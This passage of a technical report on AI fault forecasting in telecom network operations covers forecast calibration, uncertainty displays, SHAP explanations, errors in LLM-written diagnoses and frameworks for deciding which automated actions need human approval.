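The link would have another 6% chance of failing because of a circuit pack mismatch, and a 40% chance of working throughout the window.

Ciena's terminology makes the confusion more likely. Ong and colleagues call the 90% a "predictability factor" and explain it as confidence in the root cause, but elsewhere they use the same term for whether software can forecast a type of issue. There, zero means the issue is not yet predictable, below 70% means the software needs more data, and above 70% means it can predict the issue. A type of issue could score 90% on this scale even if a particular forecast of it had only a 30% chance of coming true.

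Plain labels would avoid most of these mistakes. "Chance of signal loss by Friday: 60%" and "Most likely cause: dirty connector (90%)" are hard to mix up, especially if the cause appears only after the engineer opens the forecast. To show how predictable an issue type is, a track record such as "26 of the last 40 forecasts of this kind were right" is more informative than another percentage.

The probabilities of the two causes in the example also add up to 100%, which implies that no other cause is possible. A technician who cleans the connector and checks the circuit packs without success has no guidance on what else to suspect. An "unknown" entry would at least show the engineer that the list might be incomplete.

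### Checking that 60% means 60%

A clear label is no help if the number is wrong. To check calibration, an operator can run the software in shadow mode, meaning on live data while nobody acts on its output, then group the forecasts by stated probability and count how many in each group came true. Invented results for 420 forecasts might look like this:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Failures | Observed frequency |
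|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 18 | 9% |
| 30% | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| 50% | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| 70% | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 90% | 20 | 11 | 55% |

The low probabilities are about right, but the high ones are much too high. If a repair is worth doing only when the chance of failure is above 60%, forecasts of 70% and 90% would both wrongly appear to justify it. The operator could correct the display by showing about 55% whenever the model produces 90%, and then test the correction on new data.

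The last row has only 20 forecasts, so its true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. Even the top of that range is well below 90%, so the model is almost certainly overconfident, but the operator shouldn't treat 55% as exact. For the same reason, a display that shows 61.3% implies more precision than the records support, so it is better to round to the nearest 5% or 10%.

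Overconfidence can come from the way developers train a model. Because failures are rare, developers often feed it a mixture in which failures are much more common than in the real network. If half the training examples were failures and the developers made no correction, the scores would have to be converted as follows, where *b* is the share of components that really fail:

real odds = odds from the score × *b* / (1 − *b*)

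A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. In the earlier port example, where *b* is 0.1%, the real odds would be about 0.009 to 1, or a 0.9% chance of failure. The score could still rank the ports correctly, but showing it to an engineer as "90%" would overstate the chance of failure by a factor of 100.

Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. Software that gave every one of those ports a 0.1% chance of failing would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which port to visit. Overall results can also hide errors that cancel out, such as probabilities that are too high for lasers and too low for power supplies, so operators should check each main type of failure separately.

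Percentages for causes need the same test. When the software gives a cause a 90% probability, technicians should confirm it in about nine cases out of ten. The operator can check this only if technicians record the cause they found, even when it wasn't on the list.

### Showing uncertainty

The best experiments on displaying uncertainty come from weather forecasting, climate reports and public transport. They did not involve NOC staff, who have technical training and see similar forecasts every day, so the results are a guide to what an operator should test.

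Words such as "high probability" are a poor substitute for numbers. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people to interpret phrases such as "very likely", which the panel had defined numerically. Readers consistently took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. The researchers recommended giving the phrase and the number together. Ciena's "high probability" might mean 60% to one engineer and 95% to another, and neither could use it to compare costs.

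People can also misunderstand a number if they don't know what it is a percentage of. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked people in five cities what such a forecast meant. New York was the only city where a majority chose the correct meaning, that it rains on three in ten days with conditions like these. Many people elsewhere thought it would rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the area. "30% risk of port failure on card 2" has the same problem, because it could refer to the whole card or to 30% of its ports. A fuller version would be "of ten cards with readings like these, about three lose a port within four days".

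In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) tested whether probabilities improve decisions. Volunteers played the manager of a road-maintenance company, who could pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if the roads froze. The choice is much like that between a repair visit and a possible outage. Volunteers given uncertainty information made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those given only a predicted temperature. Advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions by itself, but combining it with uncertainty information produced the best results. This supports showing NOC operators the probability beside the recommendation.

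### Showing when the failure may happen

A time window has its own uncertainty. "In two to four days" could mean that failure is certain and only its date is in doubt, or that there is a moderate chance of failure in that period and a smaller chance outside it. Engineers usually need to know something more specific, namely how likely the failure is before the next opportunity to fix it. A cumulative display answers that directly. With invented figures, it might read:

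| If the repair takes place | Chance that the link fails first |
|---|---|
| Tonight | 5% |
| Wednesday night | 15% |
| Thursday night | 35% |

Waiting from Wednesday to Thursday adds 20 percentage points of risk. With the $1,500 avoidable loss from the earlier cost example, that adds an expected cost of $300. Sending a crew on Wednesday is therefore better if it costs less than $300 more than sending one on Thursday.

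A chart can present the same information. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) had people decide when to leave for a bus and paid them according to the result. One display showed 50 dots spread along a timeline, each representing an equally likely arrival time. People using it earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, about five percentage points more than those who saw a single predicted time. People who saw cumulative probability curves did nearly as well. Those who saw written ranges did worse, and their results depended on which probability the range represented.

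A NOC would have to adapt the dots because many components with a forecast will not fail, whereas a bus nearly always arrives. With 20 dots and a 60% chance of failure, 12 would go on the timeline and eight in a separate area marked "no failure in this period". Leaving out those eight would make failure look certain in every forecast. Dots also take up a lot of space, so they suit the detailed view of one forecast better than a list of fifty.

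The display should give the start and end of the forecast window as dates and clock times with a time zone, because "in two to four days" becomes wrong if an engineer opens the forecast a day later. It also needs a rule for when the window ends without a failure. If the software moves the window forward each day, the same forecast can stay on the screen for months without counting as wrong. Closing the old forecast and opening a new one linked to it records that the old one was wrong, and lets the next engineer see how many times the software has already predicted this failure.

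## Explaining why a fault is predicted

A neural network that forecasts failures produces a score but no reasons. Developers add software that identifies which readings affected the score, or a language model that writes a diagnosis, to fill in the evidence and possible causes on a forecast display.

The engineers who build the model and the operators who use it need different explanations. Engineers want to know which inputs the model relies on across thousands of forecasts. If it relies heavily on a site's identification number, for example, it has probably memorised which sites used to fail, and the engineers can remove that input and retrain it. A NOC operator must decide whether to believe a single forecast. Knowing that the model usually relies on error counts is little help, because the operator needs to know what is unusual about the link in question and where to look to confirm it.

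### How feature attribution works

Feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs. The most widely used method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which adapts a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a model gives a radio link a 60% chance of failing tomorrow, based on two readings: seconds of unavailability and background errors. With invented numbers, the calculation goes like this:

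1. Average the model's forecasts over a sample of links. This baseline is 2%.
2. Give the model this link's unavailability, but fill in the background errors with values from other links. The average forecast is now 30%.
3. Do the reverse, with this link's errors and other links' unavailability. The average is 12%.
4. Give the model both of this link's readings, which produces the 60%.

How much each reading adds depends on which one goes in first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders:

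| Order | Added by unavailability | Added by background errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailability first | 28 points | 30 points |
| Errors first | 48 points | 10 points |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 38 points | 20 points |

The baseline and the SHAP values add up to the forecast:

2% + 38 + 20 = 60%

A reading that lowers the forecast gets a negative value. With dozens of readings, there are too many orders to try, so the software samples them at random. Papry and colleagues used a version that also treats the readings as independent. Telemetry readings rarely are independent, so the software may run the model on combinations that no real link could produce, such as a full day of downtime with no errors.

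### Why an attribution is not a cause

The 38 points for unavailability measure how much that input affected the model's prediction. An operator can't tell from them whether rain, a misaligned antenna or a failing power supply made the link unavailable, and each of these needs a different repair.

Papry and colleagues provide good evidence that attributions depend on the model. They applied SHAP to two models trained on the same Turkcell data. For a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, the weather had almost no effect on the forecasts. For an LSTM, an older type of network for data that change over time, temperature, rain and humidity all mattered. The links and the weather were the same, so the two sets of attributions can't both show what made the links fail. The researchers think the difference arose because the LSTM handles complex data poorly, and it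 was much less accurate than the transformer. An operator with only the LSTM could not have seen this weakness from its explanations.

Attributions also depend on the baseline, which is the sample the prediction is compared with. A reading that is common across the network in bad weather will look like an important reason if the baseline contains only healthy links, but may get a value near zero if the baseline comes from the same stormy day.

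*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) found that even data scientists often trusted SHAP and another explanation tool too much, and that few of them could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

### Using explanations to improve a model

Prometheus, the system that Papry and colleagues built, uses SHAP to find inputs that a model doesn't need. It calculates SHAP values for each correctly predicted failure, adds them up over the four days of readings, and averages them across failures. It keeps the inputs that account for 95% of the total importance. The researchers then remove the other inputs, along with the parts of the model that processed them, and retrain the model.

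In the transformer, unavailability and background errors accounted for almost 86% of the importance. The researchers removed the weather data and fixed details about each site, which cut the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) by more than half:

| Model | Parameters | F1, rural | F1, urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original | 13,400 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Transformer, pruned | 5,800 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
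| LSTM, original | 154,700 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| LSTM, pruned | 11,000 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The transformer's improvement in the urban case matters most to a NOC. Precision rose from 0.58 to 0.73, so the share of forecasts that were false fell from 42% to 27%, and recall also rose. The LSTM's gains were smaller than the variation between test periods, so they may be due to chance, but the pruned LSTM did at least as well as the full one with 7% of the parameters.

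Papry and colleagues also checked whether the attributions reflected what the model relied on. Given only the readings for unavailability and background errors, the pruned transformer kept 96% of its F1 score on the rural data and 67% on the urban data. Without unavailability, its F1 score fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the model relies on these readings, but it doesn't show that an operator could use them to judge a forecast.

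Prometheus explains only forecasts that turned out to be right. An operator reading a new forecast doesn't yet know whether it is right, and at a precision of 0.73, about one urban forecast in four is false. If false forecasts also come with high values for unavailability, the explanation can't help an operator tell them from correct ones. The researchers suspect that the way the original model used unavailability may have caused some of its false alarms in the city. They did not test the explanations with operators.

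One suggestion is to add counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change in the readings that would alter the forecast. A statement such as "This link would not be on the list if its errors had stayed at Monday's level" is easier to check than a bar chart, because an engineer can look up whether something unusual happened on Tuesday.

### Explaining a single alert

In *Untangling Co-Drift*, Hossain and Aljoby (2026) extend their MILD system, which attaches an explanation to each alert. MILD is for networks whose operators state service goals, such as a maximum response time, and leave software to work out the settings. It monitors three services that such a network needs to run itself. One collects telemetry, another analyses it, and a third carries out the resulting changes.

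Because the services depend on each other, a fault in one soon affects the others. If the analytics service runs short of processing power, data pile up in the telemetry queue and requests for changes slow down, so all three look faulty. MILD therefore estimates each service's risk of failure and, separately, the probability that it is the source of the fault. It then uses SHAP to explain the risk score of the most likely source.

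Hossain and Aljoby tested the extended system on synthetic data and on two test networks, one made up of small software services and one that imitates a link between a local site and a cloud data centre:

| Test | Failures detected | Source correctly named | Average lead time | False alerts a day (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 99% | 90% | 100 minutes | 5.0 (1) |
| Software services | 91% | 67% | 32 minutes | 8.2 (3) |
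| Site-to-cloud network | 92% | 89% | 9 minutes | 8.3 (3) |

When MILD names the wrong service as the source of a fault, the SHAP chart explains that service's score instead of the real source's. In the earlier paper, Hossain and Aljoby found that most of these mistakes happened early in an episode, when a service affected by the fault showed signs of trouble before the source did. The explanation is therefore least reliable early in an episode, when the operator has the most time to act on it.

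Their example of an analytics alert also shows that a correct attribution can be hard to read. The risk score was 0.896. The analytics service's current throughput raised it the most, memory and disk use also raised it, and average throughput over the past five minutes lowered it. An operator would see two throughput bars pointing in opposite directions. Hossain and Aljoby interpret this as an emerging workload imbalance, which is reasonable, but an operator would need to know the model's inputs to reach the same conclusion. A plot of throughput over the past hour would probably be more useful to the person on shift.

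MILD's estimates of the time left before a failure can also mislead. In one example, models with horizons of 120, 60 and 20 minutes raised their first alerts 128, 97 and 42 minutes before the failure. Under MILD's rule, the 60-minute model's alert meant that the failure was between 20 and 60 minutes away, when it was 97 minutes away. The 20-minute model's alert meant that it was at most 20 minutes away, when it was 42. An operator who believed these limits might rush a repair or call out a crew that could have waited. A NOC should compare the limits with its own records before showing them to operators.

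Hossain and Aljoby did not test their explanations on operators either, and none of their results come from a production network.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn telemetry into a diagnosis that reads as if a colleague wrote it. According to *RCA Copilot* (2025), an early system wrote its diagnoses from little more than an incident's title and description. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) describes a later system at Microsoft that first collects diagnostic data from several sources, then predicts a category of cause and writes an explanation. The additional data gives the model more evidence, but the model can still write a convincing account of events that didn't happen.

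*Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) describes a small off-the-shelf language model that misdiagnosed a failure in a cloud system. The model answered that a network attack had hit the website's front end at 18:11, but the real cause was a fault in one of the underlying servers. The server's available memory had crossed its limit at 18:11, which never happened in the fault-free periods used for comparison. The best evidence of a front-end fault was two error messages. Choosing the largest anomaly would also have given the wrong answer, because it was in a checkout service that only began to behave abnormally three minutes later. After further training, the same model gave the correct answer.

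Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, looked for such errors systematically by running six openly available language models through 48,000 simulated diagnoses of cloud faults. They sorted the reasoning errors into 16 types, including naming components that don't match the data, misreading measurements, putting events in the wrong order and proposing mechanisms without evidence. Earlier studies had mostly scored the final answer, so a model could get full marks for a correct guess with bad reasons. An operator who saw only those reasons would have learned to trust faulty explanations.

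The best protection is to tie each statement to a source record, a device and a time. For the optical link in the earlier display example, that might look like this:

| Statement | Source record | Device | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return loss fell from 38 to 31 dB | Optical readings | Port 4, card 2 | Monday 09:00 to Wednesday 09:00 |
| Nobody has worked on the link | Maintenance log | Northfield exchange | Past seven days |
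| The connector is dirty | None (inference) | Port 4, card 2 | Unknown |

Ordinary software can check that each record exists and contains the stated value, and remove any statement that fails. The table also separates what the equipment measured from what the model inferred. *Root Cause Analysis Method Based on Large Language Models* (2026) includes a diagnosis in roughly this form. The diagnosis attributes a failure to a shopping-cart service and cites error codes from three copies of the service, a response time of 97 seconds and 40 log entries. An engineer could look up all of these in a few minutes.

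A diagnosis can cite real records and still be wrong. The two front-end error messages existed, so the network-attack diagnosis could have passed a check of its sources. To catch such mistakes, the display should also show the best evidence for another cause. It should also show how often the same readings occur when nothing is wrong, because an error message that appears every night is weak evidence even if the model quotes it accurately.

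If a language model explains a score that came from a different model, it may also give a sensible account of why lasers fail in general when the forecast depended on something else. Giving the language model the attributions reduces this problem, but the display should still label its account of the physical cause as an inference.

### Ranked suspects at Alibaba

A ranked list shows operators other possible causes as well as the most likely one. *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BiAn, a system built on language models for Alibaba Cloud's network. After an incident, BiAn reads the monitoring data and ranks the devices most likely to be at fault for operators, with reasons. The company reported that, over ten months of use, BiAn cut the time needed to find the cause by 20.5%, and by 55.2% for high-risk incidents.

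This is some of the best evidence that such a tool helps network staff, because it comes from real incidents in a large network. But operators received the ranking and the reasons together, so a good ranking without explanations might have saved nearly as much time. BiAn also works on failures that have already happened, when there is usually far more evidence than for a forecast.

### Declining to name a cause

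When the evidence is too weak, a system can decline to name a cause, which is called abstention. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes CoreSec, which diagnoses network incidents in Microsoft's Azure data centres. These networks have many parallel paths through several layers of switches, so they keep working even though 0.3% to 1% of links have some problem at any time. Azure's earlier software added up weighted evidence and always named the component with the highest total as the cause. Because of the many unrelated faults, it named a component even when the network wasn't responsible, and 18% to 22% of its diagnoses were false positives.

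CoreSec gives each source of telemetry a role instead of a weight. For the cable between a server and its switch, the roles are:

| Role | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requisite | Loss-of-signal report from the server's network card | If it is missing or out of date, the check abstains |
| Sufficient | Timeout reports from the server | Enough to blame the cable without other evidence |
| Required | Trend in transmission errors | Must fit a cable fault, but can't decide the matter alone |
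| Optional | Recent software events on the switch | Adds support only |

CoreSec runs five such checks in parallel, one for each type of component. If at least two-thirds of the switches below a larger switch look unhealthy, it attributes the fault to the larger one. It repeats the analysis every five minutes as new data arrive and abstains if the evidence is still insufficient after 16 minutes.

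About 60% of abstentions are due to missing or outdated telemetry, 39% to conflicting evidence, and 1% to incidents spanning several clusters or a whole data centre. Gaikwad and Pandey argue that a single score with a cut-off can't distinguish these cases. Engineers need to know the reason because missing telemetry calls for a check of the monitoring equipment, while conflicting evidence calls for a closer look at the network.

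An abstention stops automatic repairs and sends the incident to an engineer, with a list of the sources that lacked fresh data and the components that looked partly suspicious. Operators told Gaikwad and Pandey that they preferred this to a confident wrong answer, which could take them 20 minutes to disprove. Internal reviews found that abstention cut wrongly triggered repairs by more than 80%.

Over three years and more than 700,000 incidents, false positives fell below 1%. Engineers reduced abstentions from 10% to 1.5% by adding telemetry sources, without changing the thresholds. That is a good sign, since a team could also reduce abstentions by letting the system guess more often.

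The accuracy figures are less certain than they look because engineers could see CoreSec's answer when they decided the true cause after each incident. Gaikwad and Pandey acknowledge this and point out that the drop in wrongly triggered repairs doesn't depend on those judgements. Their comparison also lists the old system's false positives on the same 712,345 incidents. These counts appear to be the old error rate applied to new incidents, because they are exactly 18% and 22% of the total and the researchers list running the old system on those incidents as future work.

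Forecasting software could give a forecast even when it abstains from naming a cause. After a warning such as "This link will probably fail by Friday, cause unknown, no optical readings since 06:00", a NOC can still move traffic to another path and send a technician with a wider range of spare parts. The software would probably abstain on causes more often than at Azure, because there is less evidence before a failure.

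### Do explanations improve decisions?

Developers often assume that operators will make better decisions if they can see the reasons for a forecast. The best-known experiments on this had mixed results, and they tested members of the public on short tasks rather than network staff.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. In a NOC, operators would then accept more correct forecasts but also order more unnecessary site visits because of wrong ones.

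Showing people how a model works can also make its mistakes harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw only its predictions, and others also saw how it weighted each feature. The second group was worse at spotting and correcting large errors, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. A SHAP chart with 20 bars could similarly keep an engineer from noticing that a reading is impossible.

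Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. People accepted wrong advice less often when the mazes were hard and the explanation made errors easy to see. The explanation had little benefit when checking it took as much effort as solving the maze. The results favour a link to the relevant measurement over a paragraph of reasoning, because an engineer can check the measurement in seconds.

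The timing of the advice also matters. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think first, such as asking for their own answer before showing the system's. People using these designs accepted wrong advice less often, though they still accepted some. For expensive repairs, a NOC could similarly show the engineer the telemetry and ask for a likely cause before showing the system's prediction.

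Network engineers know their equipment far better than these volunteers knew the tasks, so they may be better at spotting a bad explanation. They may also be busier and more used to following the system. An operator can test whether explanations help its staff by showing them the same wrong forecasts with and without explanations and comparing the catch rate, the share that they reject or correct. Asking staff which version they prefer is not a substitute, because in the study by Buçinca and colleagues, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that did most to stop them accepting wrong advice.

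## Deciding which actions need human approval

A system can forecast faults well and still give an operator no good reason to let it act alone. Suppose a forecast has a 90% chance of being right, the software names the right cause for 80% of the faults it forecasts correctly, and its chosen repair works in 90% of those cases. The chance that its action fixes a real problem is:

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 65%

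In the other 35% of cases, the action achieves nothing or interrupts customers whose service was working. Precision and recall don't measure that harm. A forecaster that has only run in shadow mode has never changed the network, so its record contains no evidence about side effects. The operator has to decide separately, for each type of action, whether the software may take it without human approval.

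### TM Forum's autonomous network levels

TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers, publishes a six-level scale that many operators use to describe their progress towards automation. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) divides network management into five tasks and assigns each one to people, to the system, or to both:

| Task | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
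|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | People | Both | System | System | System | System |
| Awareness | People | Both | Both | System | System | System |
| Analysis | People | People | Both | Both | System | System |
| Decision | People | People | People | Both | System | System |
| Intent | People | People | People | People | Both | System |

Awareness means collecting and filtering data. Analysis includes diagnosis and prediction. Intent means turning the operator's goals into instructions and checking whether the network meets them. Levels 1 to 4 apply to selected scenarios, such as fault management in the radio network, while Level 5 covers all scenarios.

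3GPP uses nearly the same table for mobile networks. ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Levels of autonomous network* (2024), which republishes the 3GPP specification, describes how faults are handled at each level. People do all the fault prediction up to Level 2. At Level 3, the software predicts certain faults and chooses how to recover from them under rules set by people. At Level 4, it predicts, diagnoses and decides without human intervention.

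At every level, a decision that a person has reviewed takes priority over a conflicting one from the software. But ETSI doesn't specify how people and software should share a task, so "both" could mean that an engineer approves every action or steps in once a month. ETSI also excludes physical repairs, such as replacing a failed board that has no backup, so a Level 5 network could still need technicians.

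At Level 4, TM Forum's target for fault management still includes human review of high-risk commands and certain remote repairs. Under the target, the system should handle at least 90% of the types of fault case automatically. The remaining types could include the most dangerous ones, so an engineer who knows only that a network is at Level 4 can't tell whether restarting equipment needs approval. The rating may also cover only part of the network, because TM Forum's *Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology v1.2.0 (IG1252)* allows operators to assess part of a network on its own.

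### Levels of authority

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of software that helps run online services, propose a scale based on the strongest thing a system does without a new human decision:

| Level | What the system may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Offline analytic | Score or rank the data it receives | Interpret the results and act |
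| 1: Copilot | Find information, explain it and recommend actions | Choose the evidence and carry out the action |
| 2: Read-only investigator | Choose its own queries, but change nothing | Approve the conclusions and every change |
| 3: Supervised operator | Carry out a limited action after approval | Authorise each action |
| 4: Bounded closed loop | Carry out reversible actions approved in advance | Set the policy and review exceptions |

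The same level number means different things on the two scales. Software that restarts equipment only when an engineer approves would be at Level 2 on TM Forum's scale, because people make the decisions and the system executes them, but at Level 3 on the scale in Zhao and colleagues' survey. TM Forum's Level 4 can cover a whole workflow, while the survey's Level 4 covers only a list of reversible actions. An operator buying software should therefore ask the supplier which scale it is using and then request the list of actions.

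Both scales resemble older research on aircraft and other control systems. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying out the action. Their scale for decisions has ten points. At point 5 the computer acts only if a person approves, at point 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action, and at point 7 the computer acts and then informs the person. If the engineer on duty is busy with another outage, the action waits for approval at point 5 but goes ahead at points 6 and 7.

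A cautious operator might automate all data collection and forecasting but leave every decision to engineers. TM Forum's table would place the operator's analysis at Level 4 and its decisions at Level 2. If its managers have promised a higher overall level, they have a reason to automate decisions even where better forecasts would help customers more.

### What researchers have tested

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models. They classified each by the authority it used when researchers evaluated it, even if its design allowed more:

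| Authority in the evaluation | Systems |
|---|---|
| Gives advice | 14 |
| Investigates without changing anything | 6 |
| Acts after human approval | 0 |
| Acts alone within limits | 2 |

These are mostly cloud systems, so they provide little direct evidence about telecom networks. Cloud software can often replace a failed program with an identical copy in seconds, but a telecom network may have only one fibre link to a village.

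The two systems that act alone are Nissist and STRATUS. Nissist follows troubleshooting guides, carrying out the steps that its tools support and passing the rest to engineers. Its evaluation involved 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, with no analysis of whether it could reverse its actions. STRATUS can undo its changes if they make the service worse, but only if the undo function works correctly and nobody else changes the system at the same time. Researchers have tested it only on simulated incidents. Neither system has the survey's highest grade of evidence, which requires a controlled comparison of outcomes in a live service.

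The table has an empty row because none of the 22 evaluations tested software that acts after human approval. This gap matters to a NOC because acting after approval is the obvious next step for an operator whose software already gives good advice. The audit doesn't suggest that this approach fails, but operators who adopt it will have to collect their own evidence.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, which covers networks and cloud services, also found fairly strong evidence for retrieving information and diagnosing faults, but much less complete evidence for changing configurations and running closed loops.

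The best evidence that acting on forecasts can work comes from older software such as Narya, a cloud system that predicts failures and takes preventive action to protect customers' virtual machines. Narya has 15 months of production results. Zhao and colleagues attribute the strength of this evidence to the system's narrow set of actions and safety conditions. The results support giving software a few well-defined permissions, but they don't show that a general-purpose agent could safely choose among all the commands a network accepts.

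### A procedure for assigning authority

An operator should assign authority to a specific action under specific conditions. "Network changes" is too broad, because it covers both adjusting a timer and shutting down a city's main router. For each action, five questions settle most of the matter:

1. **Reversibility.** Can staff or software restore the earlier state, and has anyone tested this recently? If not, a person approves the action.
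2. **Customers exposed.** How many people would lose service if the action went wrong, including those on any equipment that takes over the load? Above a limit set by the operator, a person approves it.
3. **Verification.** Can software check soon afterwards that service is healthy, using measurements other than the forecast itself? If not, a person approves it.
4. **Forecast confidence.** Is the calibrated probability of failure high enough for the action to be worth its cost and risk? If not, the system collects more data or leaves the equipment alone.
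5. **Lead time.** Is there time for someone to approve the action and for the work to finish before the predicted failure? If so, asking costs little. If not, the system may act alone, but only if the action has passed the other four tests.

Lead time comes last because urgency doesn't make an action any safer. If a forecast gives two minutes' warning and the only available action is irreversible, the NOC should use those minutes to prepare for the failure, for example by alerting the repair crew. High confidence in a forecast also can't make up for not meeting the first three tests. A system that predicts a port failure with 99% confidence may still choose a command that disconnects the whole site.

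The answers depend on the operator's own limits, and some laws require human oversight whatever the answers are. Zhao and colleagues also emphasize reversibility and verification, and recommend starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. In their approach, the system first works through past incidents, then observes live ones without changing anything, then acts with approval, and only then acts alone within limits.

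Zhao and colleagues also advise teams to monitor rollbacks and human overrides. If unsupported actions increase or telemetry coverage changes, they recommend withdrawing the system's authority and returning it to shadow mode until there is new evidence. A network operator would have particular reason to do this after a software update that changes how equipment counts errors, because the forecasts could suddenly become wrong.

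### Four common actions

Applied to four actions that a forecast might lead to, the procedure gives these results:

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Customers exposed | When can software check the result? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a ticket | Yes | None | Immediately | Act alone, up to a daily limit |
| Send a technician | Only before departure | Usually few | After the visit | Ask first |
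| Move traffic off a suspect link | Usually, within minutes | Everyone on both paths | Within minutes | Act alone within limits |
| Restart a line card | No, the interruption has already happened | Everyone on the card | Within minutes | Ask first |

Opening a ticket is safe enough for the software to do without approval, even when the probability of failure is fairly low. The main danger is creating too many tickets. In the earlier port example, a 1% false-positive rate would create about 500 unnecessary tickets a week, so the system needs a daily limit on new tickets and a way to merge duplicates.

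A site visit takes hours of a technician's time that can't be recovered, and the technician may disturb a neighbouring cable. Forecasts that justify a visit usually give at least a day's warning, so waiting half an hour for a dispatcher's approval does little harm. Software could still book a provisional visit without approval, since the dispatcher can easily cancel it before the technician leaves.

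Moving traffic is the best candidate for a closed loop, provided that a working backup path exists. The danger is that the backup becomes overloaded or fails for the same reason as the original link. Suitable limits might be:

- The backup would be no more than 70% full after the move.
- The two paths do not share a cable or a power supply.
- Nobody is working on the backup.
- The system moves one link at a time and no link more than twice a day.
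- The traffic returns to the original path if packet loss rises and that path is still healthy.

Moving traffic off only one link at a time protects the network from a faulty sensor or a bad model update, which could make dozens of healthy links look suspect at once. The daily limit stops the system from moving traffic back and forth as a forecast rises and falls. If any of the conditions isn't met, an engineer must approve the move.

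Whether restarting a line card needs human approval can depend on the card's state. A line card is a plug-in board that connects many customers or links. Restarting a working card interrupts all of them for several minutes, and an ageing card may not start again. An engineer should therefore approve the restart and, if the lead time allows, schedule it for the night. If the card has already failed and carries no traffic, a restart can do little further harm, so the operator could let the software try it once without approval.

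TM Forum's scale would not separate these cases. ETSI lists resetting hardware as a Level 1 capability because the software only carries out a recovery that a person has specified. A low level of autonomy can therefore include very disruptive commands.

### When waiting costs more than a wrong action

Approval prevents some wrong actions, but it also delays the right ones. Waiting costs more than it saves when:

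chance of failure while waiting × avoidable loss > chance that the action is wrong × catch rate × harm from a wrong action

With invented figures for a 15-minute wait, two of the actions look like this:

| | Move traffic | Restart a working line card |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure while waiting | 30% | 1% |
| Loss avoided by acting at once | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| **Expected cost of waiting** | **$1,200** | **$40** |
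| Chance that the action is wrong | 40% | 40% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harm from a wrong action | $200 | $10,000 |
| **Expected saving from approval** | **$40** | **$2,000** |

For the traffic move, waiting for approval causes 30 times as much loss as it prevents, even though four in ten moves are unnecessary. For the restart, approval prevents 50 times as much loss as the delay causes. The forecasts are equally reliable for both actions, so the difference comes from the consequences of acting and the time available.

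The calculation leaves out the engineer's time and the correct actions that engineers wrongly refuse, both of which weaken the case for requiring approval. The result also depends heavily on the catch rate. If engineers approve everything, the catch rate is zero, and approval adds a delay without preventing any mistakes.

Rare, expensive outages can reverse this result. Suppose one unnecessary traffic move in 200 overloads the backup and causes a $2 million outage. The average cost of an unnecessary move rises from $200 to about $10,200, and approval then saves $2,040, more than the $1,200 cost of waiting. Limiting the backup's load would address the danger more directly than requiring approval for every move, because an engineer deciding in a hurry might not notice that the backup is nearly full.

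Approval is hardly possible when lead times are very short. Hossain and Aljoby's system gave an average of nine minutes' warning on their site-to-cloud test network, so a 15-minute approval would usually arrive after the failure. The operator then has to choose between acting automatically and accepting the failure. Whether there is time for approval may also depend on the time of day, since a NOC that responds in two minutes at noon might take 20 minutes at night.

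### What operators say they allow

Public statements usually describe what a system can do but seldom which actions need approval. Deutsche Telekom makes one of the clearest claims of autonomy. Its RAN Guardian Agent, built with Google Cloud for the radio access network (RAN), searches public sources for upcoming events and checks whether nearby antennas can handle the crowds. It recommends changes and can carry them out, for example by reallocating network resources. The company reports that work that once took about an hour now takes a few minutes.

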